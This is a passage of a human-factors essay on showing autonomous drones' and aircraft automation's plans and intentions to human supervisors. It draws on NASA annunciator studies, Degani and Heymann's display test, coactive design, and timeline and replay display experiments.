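| Armed trigger, no active plan | Expects somebody to decide at 30%, with time to influence the choice | Knows that B will react at 30%, but may expect it to land on the spot | Expects B at the bridge at 14:20 however low its charge |
| Intention long after its decision | Takes the 09:30 entry for old news and expects B to stay in sector 2 | Sees "depart 14:06" and may expect B to fly home | Expects the inspection, but may be surprised when B leaves the sector at 14:06 |
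| New path, same intention | Sees "new route chosen" and may think B has given up the bridge | Sees "helicopter in valley" and may expect B to land or turn back | Expects B east of the hill and may send drone A to the west |
| Decision reversed before execution | Expects B on the west bank after missing the 14:03 entry | Sees "power line down" and may expect B to cancel the inspection | Expects the east bank, but may think the choice more settled than it is |

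These mistakes follow from the example and the definitions, and nobody has measured how often people would make them. The battery mistake in the last column is the most dangerous, because the supervisor would be wrong about B's destination. A list of intentions that included the dormant ones would prevent it. After the route change, only an upper entry in B's stack of plans is new, so the supervisor needs to see more than the bottom entry to tell A and B apart.

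### Modes on the flight deck

One mode, or control state, can serve several intentions. Drone B might be in "hold altitude" while it searches a field, waits until it is due at the bridge, or stays below a helicopter. The motors behave in much the same way each time, but B's next action will be different in each case. A supervisor who knew only the mode would have to work out the intention from other information.

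Airline pilots have had this problem for decades. A strip at the top of their main display, the flight mode annunciator, shows which modes the automatic flight system is using. On an MD-11 airliner, the strip might read "340 PITCH | NAV1 | IDLE 14000". This means the aircraft is holding 340 knots by raising or lowering its nose, a navigation system is steering, the engines are at idle, and the target altitude is 14,000 feet. The strip shows how the aircraft is controlling its speed and height, but not why it is flying that way.

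The same modes can serve opposite purposes. *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a wheel that sets the rate of climb or descent on a NASA research autopilot. If the pilot selects the wheel when the aircraft is well away from its assigned altitude, the autopilot flies to that altitude and arms itself to level off there. If the aircraft is close to the assigned altitude, the autopilot disarms the level-off and flies away from that altitude. The annunciator shows "THRUST" and "V/S" (vertical speed) in both cases.

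Vertical navigation, which automates an airliner's climb and descent, makes the problem worse. During descent it is designed to follow an optimum path it has computed to the start of the final approach. The pilot presses one button, and the function adopts one of six behaviours depending on where the aircraft is relative to that path. Sherry and colleagues found that the same pair of modes, PITCH and IDLE THRUST, appeared for four of the function's behaviours. These included returning to the path after a late start, joining it after an early start, and descending in a way that protected the aircraft's speed.

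The function also changes its behaviour without pilot input. When the aircraft exceeds the planned speed by a threshold, typically 20 knots, the function stops following the path and controls speed instead. The displays generally do not show the threshold, so the pilot cannot see the trigger in advance or the decision itself, only the new mode on the strip. Airbus added a triple click to announce some rare changes of this kind. A pilot who hears it knows that the mode has changed, but still has to work out what the aircraft will do.

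Pilots can make mistakes as a result. For example, a pilot who wants to descend faster may extend the airbrakes. If the function is following its path, the aircraft keeps descending at the same rate, and the engines add thrust to maintain speed despite the extra drag.

### Naming the behaviour instead of the mode

In the NASA report *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Feary, McCrobie and colleagues tested an annunciator that named what the guidance system was doing. They had first surveyed 203 MD-11 pilots at Federal Express, and 58% reported unexplained altitude errors at least occasionally. An earlier analysis had found that the software used 289 rules to choose the aircraft's targets and modes. No pilot could be expected to apply all these rules in flight, and the existing displays did not show their result directly.

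The new annunciator replaced the speed and altitude modes with one of eight names: climb, climb intermediate level, cruise, descent, early descent, late descent, descent intermediate level and descent overspeed. Late descent and descent overspeed show why the change mattered. In a late descent, the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have started down, usually because air traffic control kept it high. The guidance system puts the engines at idle and raises the target speed to about 10 knots below the limit to get back to the path quickly. In a descent overspeed, the computed path has turned out too steep. The system holds the speed steady because the path becomes shallower lower down and will meet the aircraft again.

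| Situation | Existing annunciator | New annunciator |
|---|---|---|
| Late descent | 355 PITCH, NAV1, IDLE 14000 | 355, NAV1, LATE DESCENT 14000 |
| Descent overspeed | 340 PITCH, NAV1, IDLE 14000 | 340, NAV1, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

On the existing strip, only the target speed differs. A pilot who missed that difference could be surprised when the aircraft accelerated, and might not realize that an aircraft in a late descent is more likely to miss an altitude restriction further along the route.

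Feary and colleagues randomly divided 27 MD-11 pilots into three groups of nine. The first group flew a simulator with the existing annunciator and no extra training. The second used the same annunciator after taking a computer course of up to two hours on vertical guidance. The third took the same course, with pictures of the new annunciator, and then flew with the new one. Each pilot flew from Portland to Seattle, keeping the automation fully engaged for as long as possible. The experimenters stopped the simulator eight times to ask what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next after a specified change. At each stop, the pilot also predicted the next annunciator reading by moving strips of words and numbers on a cardboard-style template.

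| Average score | New annunciator and training | Training only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current speed target, altitude target and behaviour (21 questions) | 19.2 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Next speed target, altitude target and behaviour (24 questions) | 20.0 | 18.6 | 14.7 |
| Next altitude target alone (8 questions) | 7.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Next annunciator reading | 91% | 86% | 79% |

The question scores come from the appendix, which conflicts with the main text in places. For example, the main text gives the untrained group 79% on the questions about what came next, but the appendix score of 14.7 out of 24 is 61%. Overall, the group with the new annunciator scored significantly higher than the group with neither aid. The training-only group also scored higher than the untrained group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

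The result supports naming the behaviour, but less strongly than the gap between the outer columns suggests. No group used the new annunciator without training, so only the comparison with the training-only group isolates the display's effect, and there the gaps are smaller. Feary and colleagues also acknowledge that the new annunciator made the test easier. Its users chose one behaviour name for the template where the others chose two modes, and the same names appeared on the question sheets. However, the pilots with the new annunciator had the least experience of the MD-11, averaging 604 hours against 1,672 in the untrained group, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

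Most of the pilots who used the new annunciator wanted it on their aircraft, but several missed the modes it had removed. One pointed out that controlling speed by pitch can cause the tail to strike the runway, so pilots need to know when the aircraft is doing it. Another felt surer of the phase of flight, but not necessarily of what the avionics were doing. Modes are a poor guide to intentions, but they are still useful to a pilot who may have to take over the controls.

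"Late descent" is close to an intention in the sense used for drone B, because it names a purpose that the guidance system will pursue for several minutes through many small changes of pitch. But it doesn't state when the behaviour ends, so a pilot has to know from training that it ends once the aircraft has regained its path. The appendix to the NASA report sketches a fuller design, the "Intentional FMA", which restores the control modes beneath the behaviour name, gives the source of each target, such as an air traffic clearance, and reserves space for the next behaviour and its targets. The simulator pilots flew only the simpler version.

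## Why a supervisor needs to see intentions, and the objections

The argument for showing a supervisor what each vehicle intends has five premises:

1. A supervisor can stop or change an action only before it becomes irreversible.
2. To act that early, the supervisor has to predict the action.
3. A vehicle's present behaviour does not settle its future behaviour.
4. The plan a vehicle is committed to predicts what it will do next, and its alternate plans predict what it will do if that plan fails.
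5. Reading these plans costs the supervisor less attention than it saves.

Few people would dispute that a supervisor has to act early. The objections are mostly about how much of a plan a supervisor needs to see, and whether anyone has time to read it.

### The time available to intervene

An intervention has five steps. The supervisor notices a sign of trouble, understands what it means, decides what to do and sends a command, and the vehicle then carries out the command. The intervention succeeds only if

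t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(transmit) + t(take effect) ≤ t(left)

Here t(left) runs from the first sign the supervisor could notice to the moment when nobody can prevent the action any more.

Suppose drone B has plenty of charge and at 14:15:30 is flying down the river towards a weir. It will then continue to the east bank and inspect the bridge from there. The crew of a rescue helicopter radios that it is about to lower a winch over the east bank. Beyond the weir the river runs through a narrow cutting where B can't turn round. B will enter the cutting at 14:17:00, so the supervisor has 90 seconds to act. The times below are invented.

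| Step | Plan on the screen | Only position and heading on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the helicopter crew's message | 15 s | 15 s |
| Understand that B will be in the way | 10 s | 50 s |
| Decide to hold B at the weir | 20 s | 20 s |
| Transmit the command | 5 s | 5 s |
| B checks the command and stops | 15 s | 15 s |
| Total | 65 s | 105 s |

When the screen shows the plan, the supervisor can stop B with 25 seconds to spare. Otherwise, the supervisor has to open the mission file to find out which bank B will use, and the command takes effect 15 seconds too late. A supervisor who waited to see which way B went after the weir would have no time to stop it, because B would already be in the cutting.

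The display shortens only some of the steps. If a satellite link added 30 seconds to the transmission, the total would be 95 seconds even with the plan on the screen. B would then need a different rule, such as waiting at the weir for approval.

A display also does not guarantee that anyone will look at it. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to make sure.

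The time left to intervene also depends on how early the first sign appears. Klein and colleagues give the example of ice building up on an aircraft's wing. The automation corrects for the uneven lift without any signal to the crew, who may discover the problem only when the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late and unprepared. An earlier signal would give them more time, even if they reacted no faster.

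A supervisor can lose the chance to change an action before the action begins. If B loses its radio link at 14:10, it starts descending to the school field at 14:11, but the supervisor can't choose another field after 14:10. Because nobody can know in advance when a link will fail, the supervisor has to check this fallback while the link still works, perhaps long before any sign of trouble.

### Degani and Heymann's test

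Two vehicles that behave identically now can behave differently a minute later. In the early 2000s, Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher, and Michael Heymann, an Israeli computer scientist, developed a formal way to check whether a display hides such differences.

Their method starts with a model of the machine as a set of internal states and the events that move it from one state to another. The designer then sorts the states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart to do the task. In simplified notation, let d(s) be what the display shows in state s, c(s) the class that s belongs to, and δ(s, e) the state that follows when event e occurs in s. The display is inadequate if there are two states and an event for which

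d(s₁) = d(s₂) and c(δ(s₁, e)) ≠ c(δ(s₂, e))

The two states look the same, but the same event leads to results that differ in a way that matters to the task.

Suppose drones A and B are both searching a flooded area, and the screen shows "SURVEYING, 34%" for each. A's battery rule sends it home at 20% and B's at 30%, so when both reach 30%, A stays and B leaves. The supervisor needs to know which drone will keep covering its sector, but the display doesn't show this. A supervisor who was counting on B learns that it is leaving only when it turns for home.

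The different labels "A" and "B" help only a supervisor who knows which rule each drone follows, so Degani and Heymann's method also models what the user has learned about the machine. "SURVEYING UNTIL 30%" would pass the method's test without relying on memory. Giving both drones the same threshold and teaching it to every supervisor would also pass, but that changes the machine instead of the display.

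The annunciator for the vertical-speed wheel on NASA's research autopilot fails in the same way, because it reads the same before two opposite manoeuvres.

Designers can also use the test to decide what a display can leave out. For example, B's camera may be using either of two exposure settings. If no event would make the difference matter to the search, the supervisor doesn't need to see which setting is in use. Degani and Heymann later used this reasoning to generate displays automatically from a model of the machine.

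The result depends on how well the designer chooses the classes. If the designer of the flood display had not thought of helicopters, they might have put "crossing to the east bank" and "crossing to the west bank" in the same class, and a display that hid the choice would have passed. A complete vehicle's software may also have too many states to check automatically. Finally, any visible difference is enough to pass the test, so a threshold in tiny grey type passes as easily as one in large letters.

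### What a plan predicts, and whether a goal would do

A committed plan is a good guide to what a vehicle will do until the condition that ends the commitment occurs. After that, the alternate plan is the better guide. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) discusses a US Air Force system for countering small drones that proposes responses to a person but may have the authority to act by itself under certain conditions. Operators who don't understand those conditions can find the automatic action confusing, and may then trust and rely on the system less appropriately.

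There is some direct evidence that showing the branches of a plan helps. *Communicating Agent Intentions for Human-Agent Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Porteous, Lindsay and Charles, 2023) presents a 3D display of the different ways a branching plan could unfold. In the paper's user study, seeing the branches improved people's understanding of what the agent intended and what might happen. Better understanding should shorten the second step of an intervention, but it doesn't establish that people would intervene in time.

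One objection is that the supervisor needs to see only the goal. A manager who asks for a report by Friday doesn't usually ask what order the employee will write the chapters in. In 2007 the British defence company QinetiQ announced flight trials of a system that worked in much the same way. The pilot of a Tornado jet directed a converted airliner, which stood in for a drone, and three simulated drones. The pilot gave the group goals, and software agents divided up the work and planned the routes. A pilot flying a fast jet could hardly have planned four more routes at the same time.

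Goals also change less often than plans, so if the display showed only the goal, the supervisor would not have to follow every change of route on the way to the bridge.

But in the helicopter example, the goal of photographing the bridge is the same whichever bank B uses. A supervisor who saw only the goal would be no better off than one who saw only B's position and heading, and the command would again be late. People tend to guess the missing details by imagining how they would do the job themselves. Klein and colleagues note that this often works with human teammates but usually fails with machines.

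The QinetiQ trials show that goal-level control is feasible when the software's plans are acceptable. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a plan is bad and the pilot has to stop it. The pilot also still decided whether to attack, and a person can't judge a proposed attack from its goal alone, since the approach route and timing may determine who else is in danger.

The objection is right about many details. If the valley were empty of other aircraft and people, either bank would do, and the supervisor could ignore the choice. Under Degani and Heymann's test, two plans for the same goal can share one label on the screen if no event could make the difference between them matter. When a helicopter is in the valley, the two banks need different labels.

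### Observability, predictability and directability

Seeing a plan is of little use to a supervisor who can't change it. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) therefore recommend that designers build in both observability and directability from the start. Observability lets people see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability lets them redirect it easily when they see a need.

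Later work treated predictability as a separate property. Klein and colleagues included mutual predictability, directability, and revealing status and intentions among their ten challenges. *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) then organized its account of human-robot teamwork around three properties, each of which affects different terms of the time inequality.

| Property | Definition by Johnson et al., in brief | For drone B | Effect on an intervention |
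|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Others can see the relevant parts of one's status and one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings | The screen shows B's charge and B's own record of where the helicopter is | Less time to notice and understand |
| Predictability | Others can reasonably rely on one's actions when planning their own | The supervisor knows that B will go from the weir to the east bank | An earlier first sign, and so more time left |
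| Directability | One can direct others and be directed by them | B accepts the command "hold at the weir" | Less time to transmit the command and for it to take effect |

A robot can lack all three. Johnson et al. discuss a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a science team worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They had trouble working out why it had made certain decisions, and they had no authority over the actions that only the robot could perform. A display of the robot's plan would have helped them understand its decisions, but it wouldn't have given them that authority.

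This also means engineers can't simply add a plan-intent display to finished software. An earlier paper of the same name, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues' *Coactive Design* (2010), argues that teamwork depends on matching abilities. If one party needs to know the other's status, the other must be able to report it, and a robot can use help with navigation only if its navigation algorithm accepts outside guidance. If "return home" is the only command B accepts, a supervisor who sees the conflict with the helicopter can resolve it only by giving up the inspection.

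Predictability doesn't always require a display. Johnson et al. note that it can come from an agreement made in advance, or from simple interface elements that people learn in training. It can also come from a simpler machine. Klein and colleagues observe that people readily hand tasks to a simple mechanism whose workings they can see, but hesitate to trust a complex agent as much. Making an agent more adaptable may therefore make it less predictable. A drone that always turned for home at the same battery charge and by the same route would need less explanation than one that adjusted that charge for the wind.

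Klein and colleagues argue that people need a model of the machine as a participant in the work. They reject the opposite advice, given to some developers, to build automation that people barely notice, and they point to the confusion that flight automation causes among airline pilots. Unnoticed automation is comfortable while it works, and a thermostat probably needs no plan display. But autonomous vehicles have human supervisors because the vehicles' plans will sometimes be wrong.

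### Several plans and one person

Another objection is that a screen full of plans could overwhelm the supervisor. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, warn that the demands of monitoring several robots could lead people to adopt poor decision strategies. They recommend giving people the right information at the right time without overloading them.

The problem is easy to see in the time needed to notice something. If a supervisor looks at n vehicles in turn, for g seconds each, the longest wait before looking at a given vehicle again is

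(n − 1) × g

Suppose the helicopter crew had not radioed, and the only sign of trouble was a mark beside B on the screen. With the plan displayed, the other four steps of the intervention take 50 seconds, which leaves 40 of the 90 seconds for noticing the mark. If each look takes 10 seconds, one person can be sure of seeing it in time when watching five drones, but not six.

Adding plans may also make each look longer. If a cluttered plan display makes each look take 14 seconds instead of 10, the safe number drops from five drones to three on these figures. A screen without plans is worse still, because the other four steps then take the full 90 seconds and leave no time to notice even one drone's problem.

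Whether a display saves more attention than it takes therefore depends on its design and on how often the vehicles surprise people. Suppose a supervisor looks at the drones 60 times in an hour and the plans add 4 seconds to each look, or 4 minutes in total. If the plans prevent three surprises that would each have taken a minute to sort out, they save only 3 minutes. If they add 2 seconds to each look, they take 2 minutes and still save 3. A minute during a surprise also matters more than a minute of routine checking, because the other drones go unwatched when something has already gone wrong. Experiments are needed to show how plan displays affect workload in practice.

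Johnson et al. concede that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They advise designers to provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as the work requires. For three drones that never share airspace, the supervisor may need only each drone's next task and the conditions that would end it.

Another response is to layer the information. Ernst et al. set three aims for a display for pilots who are also doing other tasks. A pilot should be able to spot a possible problem with the current mission plan quickly, then understand the proposed plans well enough to choose between them, and study them in depth only if there is time. They adapted a concept that DLR, the German Aerospace Center, developed for monitoring the condition of drones. In the valley, the top layer might be a coloured mark beside any drone whose plan conflicts with something, and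 the pilot or supervisor would open the route only for that drone.

In such a design, the software does part of the noticing, because it has to decide when to show the mark. Klein and colleagues warn that fixed alarm thresholds tend to be crossed too early or too late, so the system either interrupts people constantly or stays silent until it has almost no options left. A layered display with a badly chosen threshold could leave the supervisor worse off than a plain list of plans, because the supervisor might take the absence of a mark to mean that nothing is wrong.

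The overload objection is weaker for Waymo's agents, who handle one car's request at a time. They would mainly need to see what the car will do after each answer they could give.

### Learning the plan before the mission

A supervisor may be too busy to read even a well-designed display when a vehicle does something important. The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller has raised this objection, though he agrees that transparency is valuable. He argues that organizations often introduce automation because people are already busy, and that anything they read about the automation takes attention from something else. Sometimes the information can't reach them, for instance when an enemy jams the radio or a spacecraft is far from Earth.

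Miller proposes "displaced transparency", which means moving much of the explanation to quieter times. People can learn a vehicle's plans and rules during training and mission planning, and review its decisions in a debriefing.

He illustrates this with a reconnaissance mission. The vehicle will spend an hour flying to the search area and an hour searching. If it has found a target by then, it will monitor the target for an hour; otherwise, it will fly to an exit point. Forty-five minutes into the mission, a supervisor who helped make this plan knows without any message that the vehicle is flying to the search area, and why, and that it will begin searching in fifteen minutes. After two hours, the word "monitoring" is enough to show that it has found a target. The vehicle only needs to report its status, or perhaps only departures from the plan.

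Under Miller's proposal, the supervisor does much of the understanding before the time limit in the inequality starts to run. This is the only approach that works for drone B's landing on the school field after a lost link.

He draws on work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who treat an explanation as a way of reconciling two models, here the supervisor's and the vehicle's. An explanation is useful when those models would lead to different actions, or to the same action for different reasons. After a thorough morning briefing, a screen could therefore highlight the few places where B's current plan differs from what the supervisor learned.

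The approach has limits, some of which Miller acknowledges. If the vehicle abandons the plan and can't communicate, the supervisor won't know that their picture of it is wrong. In the flooded valley, the supervisor who took over at 13:00 missed the 09:30 briefing, and even someone who attended may have forgotten B's battery rule by 14:05. A briefing is also a poor way to convey a plan that changes several times an hour. The display has to show whatever the supervisor missed, forgot or could not have learned in advance.

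Evidence from human teams supports the debriefing half of the proposal. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples, with 2,136 participants, and found that debriefings improved effectiveness by about 25% on average compared with control groups (d = 0.67, usually considered a medium to large effect). But these were people discussing their work with other people. A drone's log may record that it turned for home at 30% but not what else its planner considered, and the drone will not learn from the discussion unless somebody changes its software.

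Miller offered his account as a set of testable predictions and sketched an experiment in which a robot fetches a medical kit from one of several rooms. The experimenter could vary what the person knows about the kits and about how the robot chooses. He predicted that people who had learned the robot's model beforehand would reach the same awareness with less time and effort, and would better predict its behaviour in situations nobody had discussed.

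Barber and colleagues take the idea closer to a working system. They divide a team's work with automation into training, a briefing before each mission, the mission and a review afterwards. During training, users of their counter-drone system would learn its purpose and design. The briefing would cover how it approaches the coming task, and the review would revisit its decisions at particular points. A supervisor could see, for example, which actions the software may take against an approaching drone, which rule of engagement allows or forbids each one, and how the permissions will change as the drone moves. Barber and colleagues expect that experienced users will eventually need only occasional clarification during a mission, so the screen can show less.

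Their paper proposes an experiment to measure the benefits of spreading information over these phases. The approach it would test builds partly on Miller's, and its predictions about experienced users are still untested. A fair experiment would need one group with the same briefing but no display, and another with the display but no briefing. Without both groups, it could not show whether either the briefing or the display can replace the other.

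### When a clear plan earns too much trust

A display could also make supervisors trust a plan too much. A line reading "Inspect bridge 14:20, east bank" looks as if somebody has checked it. Suppose B's battery gauge is faulty and shows 60% when the true charge is 35%. The plan on the screen will be complete and consistent, but B won't be able to carry it out. A supervisor who might otherwise have called the ground crew to ask how long B had been flying may see no reason to do so.

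This objection doesn't refute any of the five premises, which concern whether the supervisor can foresee what the vehicle will try to do. In this case, the display shows that accurately. The mistake is to assume that the vehicle will succeed because it is committed to trying. That mistake is easy to make, and the argument for plan displays is incomplete if it ignores what people infer from them.

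The problem would remain if the plan were hidden, because a supervisor who can't see it still has to decide how far to trust the vehicle, and will probably go by how smoothly it has behaved so far. The crew of the aircraft with ice on its wing trusted the automation because the flight was smooth, but it was smooth because the automation was compensating for the ice.

Displaying the reasons for doubt next to the plan helps more. The screen could show B's intention with a forecast, the age of the data behind it, and how often B has completed similar tasks on time. Even this may not be enough if B has a faulty gauge and its software hasn't detected the fault, though a record of three late arrivals that morning might prompt the supervisor to ask why.

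Letting supervisors choose how much detail to see is a less certain remedy. Barber and colleagues plan to offer that choice, but caution that misplaced trust may influence what supervisors choose, and that their choices may make the problem worse. A supervisor who already trusts B too much is likely to switch off the details that would have justified trusting it less.

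## Displays of past, current and future plans

Designers have shown vehicles' plans as lines on maps, bars on timelines, status labels and replays. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to classify such designs for any machine, from a drone to a factory robot. It classifies each message about an intention by what it reveals, how far into the future it extends, and which sense it uses.

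The first scale is based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, so a message can convey the machine's current state, its reasoning, or its planned actions and their likely results. On the second scale, a message may concern the immediate action, a short sequence of actions or the overall goal. On the third, it may use sight, hearing or touch. Three options on each scale give 27 combinations.

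| Message about drone B | What it reveals | How far ahead it looks | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beep as B turns | Current state | Immediate action | Hearing |
| "Passing west of the hill because of a helicopter" | Reasoning | Short sequence | Sight |
| "Pictures of the bridge by 14:32" | Planned result | Overall goal | Sight |

Sorting messages this way shows which combinations are unused. Li and colleagues suggest using touch to convey overall goals, which they think might suit supervisors. For example, a wristband could buzz when drone B's whole mission was at risk, and the supervisor would feel it while looking at drone C.

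The scheme leaves out the past, although a supervisor returning from a break needs to know about it. Its advice on timing is also doubtful. Li and colleagues recommend showing current states immediately and holding projections until the person is free. B's plan to enter the narrow cutting is a projection, so B might already be inside by the time the supervisor saw it. Li and colleagues applied the scheme to three imagined scenes, such as a delivery drone that beeps as it descends, but did not measure whether people understood the messages.

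The classification also does not specify what a message should look like. In a review for the US Army, *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) consider visual form to be as important as content, because a supervisor has to take in the information quickly.

### Routes on a map

The simplest way to show where a vehicle will go is to draw a line on a map. Shaikh and Goodrich designed an interface of this kind for a robot crossing enemy territory. It shows the path already travelled as small round footsteps, the current path as a dashed line, and a new path proposed by the robot's planner as a solid line. When a trigger occurs, two buttons appear, one to stay with the current path and one to switch to the new one.

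The colour of a path shows how it balances the operator's three objectives. Red stands for speed, green for stealth and blue for efficiency, and a mixed colour stands for a compromise. If an enemy approaches a green path, the path turns red, so the operator can see that it no longer fits the request.

A panel beside the map keeps a history of these colours. The first arrow shows the path's colour at the start, and the interface adds another arrow at each trigger. An operator who sees two green arrows followed by a red one knows that the path suited the request until recently. But the arrows are not on the map, so they don't show where the robot was when the colour changed.

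The map gives no times, so the operator can't see how soon the robot will reach a dangerous stretch. It also draws the current path to the goal without marking any condition that could end the journey early. For drone B, such a line would show the same route to the bridge and home at 31% charge as at 70%.

The line styles and colours may cause mistakes too. Somebody who expects a solid line to mean a settled route would confuse the proposal with the current plan, and some colour-blind people can't easily tell red from green. Shaikh and Goodrich found in earlier work that the palette was a useful way for people to state what they wanted, but this doesn't show that the colours help people follow what the robot is doing.

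A line on a map can also serve as a command. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes several years of work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, including a control mode called the "noodle". The operator uses the stick and throttle to bend a line extending from the nose of a drone's symbol, which sets the drone's path for the near future. Most paths took less than a minute to draw. The researchers compared this with the estimated time to fly the same paths by hand and calculated that the noodle reduced the attention needed by 90%, but the figure is only a rough guide because the flying times were hypothetical. Operators know the drone's path because they have just drawn it, but they lose this advantage if the drone later changes its own route.

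A map of several vehicles' planned routes can suggest conflicts that don't exist. For example, drone B's route home may cross drone C's search pattern, even though C will have left the area ten minutes before B arrives.

### Missions on a timeline

The Air Force laboratory built a timeline into its simulator for supervising several drones. Horizontal bars at the top of the window show the surveillance missions. Below them are four coloured bars, one for each drone, with symbols for details of its activity. The supervisor reads along a bar to follow one drone's schedule, and down the window to compare all four at a given time. The supervisor can also use the timeline to give orders, by dragging a new mission onto a drone's bar or sending a drone back to base to refuel.

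Before building it, the researchers tested basic design choices with slides and video clips. In one experiment, people were about as fast and accurate at answering questions with vertical bars as with horizontal ones, though most preferred horizontal. Another experiment showed time passing either by sliding the timeline from right to left past a fixed line marking the present, or by moving the line across a fixed timeline. People did best when the timeline slid at the faster of two speeds, especially on questions about planning. But they only had to read the display, whereas a real supervisor may also be inspecting images and answering messages.

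A later experiment tested the timeline in a full simulation, where participants carried out twelve types of supervision task with and without it. They did better on every type with the timeline, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. They even improved on tasks in other windows, which Ruff and Calhoun interpret as a sign that the timeline left participants with more attention to spare.

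This is encouraging evidence for timelines, but part of the gain may have come from easier controls rather than from seeing the plan. The timeline let participants see and change the schedule in one place, whereas without it they had to work through several windows, mainly by selecting symbols on the map. The missions were also simple, since each needed only one drone and few had tight time limits.

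The laboratory designed another timeline for strikes on targets with deadlines, with one line for each target. If one drone photographed a target and another attacked it, the supervisor would see both steps on the same line. The basic version marks the deadline and the time when the photograph will be too old to use. A second version adds coloured zones for the recommended deadline of each step, and a third also highlights the drone that the software would choose. By 2013, the laboratory had begun but not completed research on this design.

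Grouping by target and grouping by drone suit different questions. With one line per target, a supervisor could see at once if no drone was due to inspect the bridge, but might have to search several lines to find where B was going next. L-PRISM, another of the laboratory's designs, groups vehicles by the mission stage they have reached. Large shapes represent the stages, and icons inside them show which vehicles are there now. The display can also indicate which stages come before and after, but a supervisor would still need a clock time to know when B will reach the bridge.

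A timeline can make an uncertain plan look firm. A bar that starts at 14:20 has the same sharp edge whether the vehicle is almost sure to arrive or will probably turn back. The bar also doesn't show where the vehicle will be, so a supervisor needs a map as well. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) describes a workstation from Mary Cummings's laboratory at MIT that provides both. One screen shows the scheduled routes of four drones on a map with targets and threats. Another shows timelines of their missions beside the computer's recommendations for replanning. The supervisor has to match the drones on one screen with those on the other.

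### Status and progress

A route or schedule doesn't always show whether a vehicle has achieved what it planned. The status labels that Archibald and colleagues added to their belief-desire-intention program help to show this.

These labels can be correct under the program's rules and still mislead a supervisor. The program labels a request a success once a plan for handling it has run to the end. In the example of the drone that collects an object, one such plan is to return to base after a sensor fault, so a drone that flew home without the object would apparently be marked "success". The automated checks that Archibald and colleagues ran would not detect this, because they test whether a completed plan leads to the label "success", and here it does. "Returned without object" would be a safer label.

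The program bases its progress estimate on an execution trace, which lists the event that started the task, the plan chosen and the actions carried out so far. Progress is then

position of the last item in the trace ÷ length of the full trace

In the example where progress falls from 75% to 40%, plan 1 has two actions and plan 2 has three.

| Moment | Trace so far | Progress | Actions completed in this plan |
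|---|---|---|---|
| First action of plan 1 | Event, plan 1, action 1 | 3/4 = 75% | 1 of 2 |
| Just after the switch | Event, plan 2 | 2/5 = 40% | 0 of 3 |

Both percentages count the event and the choice of plan as progress, which makes a short task look further along than it is. After the switch, the agent is at 40% before it has carried out any action in the new plan.

The estimate also gives every step the same weight. Suppose the trace for B's inspection has six items: the request, the plan, leaving sector 2, flying to the weir, flying to the east bank and photographing the bridge. At 14:10 B has completed the first three, so the estimate is 50%. If B left the sector at 14:06 and will finish photographing at 14:32, it is only 4 minutes into a 26-minute job, or about 15% of the way through.

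If the agent still has to choose between continuations of different lengths, the method uses the longest, so progress can jump when the agent picks a shorter one. The software also works out every possible trace in advance, so Archibald and colleagues exclude plans that call themselves. This rules out a search that restarts itself until the drone finds somebody, because such a search has no fixed number of steps.

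Other researchers have estimated progress from the resources a task has used and the effects it has achieved. Archibald and colleagues point out that this requires detailed knowledge of each task, which can be hard to obtain. But a supervisor may not need a general measure, because "18 of 20 strips searched" or "pictures due 14:32" is easier to use than a percentage.

### Catching up after an interruption

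A supervisor who has been away for two minutes needs to know what has changed and which changes still matter. St. John and colleagues found that a text list of events helped people more than a video replay, which usually slowed them down. Scott and colleagues later suspected that the replay was badly designed, because users could not choose what to watch and nothing drew their attention to important events.

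They built a separate screen with a timeline of past events, a set of replay controls below it, and a window showing the map as it had been. Small icons called bookmarks marked each event. Each drone had a row for changes such as taking a new route or arming a weapon, and two more rows showed when threats and targets appeared or disappeared. In one version, clicking a bookmark displayed the map from that moment with the relevant object highlighted. In the other, the user could also select a period and replay it at about ten times normal speed.

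Nine students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes each. Some had no replay screen, some had the bookmarks, and some had the animated version. The experimenters interrupted each student six times with a task of about two minutes in the next room, and each time the student returned to a new situation that needed a response. In the complex situations, several responses would work, but the student could tell which was best only by knowing what had just happened. For example, if a threat area blocking a drone's route had been drifting south during the interruption, the drone should go round the north side.

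Students with a replay screen reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for students without one. The screen made no significant difference to how quickly they recovered. Scott and colleagues describe its effect on the accuracy of simple decisions as significant, but the reported p-value of 0.102 is just above their own threshold of 0.1. For complex decisions, where a record of the past should help most, there was no sign of greater accuracy (p = 0.816). Nine people in three groups are too few to establish whether the screen helps.

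Students with a replay screen usually checked both the bookmarks and the message history before acting, which may have slowed them down when the change was simple. Several found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the bookmarks for threats and targets, and used those for the drones' own status only to fill in the experimenters' event report. Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events that bear on the mission's goals. In the valley, those events would have to include B's own changes of plan, since the supervisor is relying on B to reach the bridge.

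The students also had trouble relating the old map to the present one. Scott and colleagues suggest drawing past events as traces on the current map, but warn that nobody yet knew how this would affect recovery. Shaikh and Goodrich's footsteps similarly show a robot's past positions.

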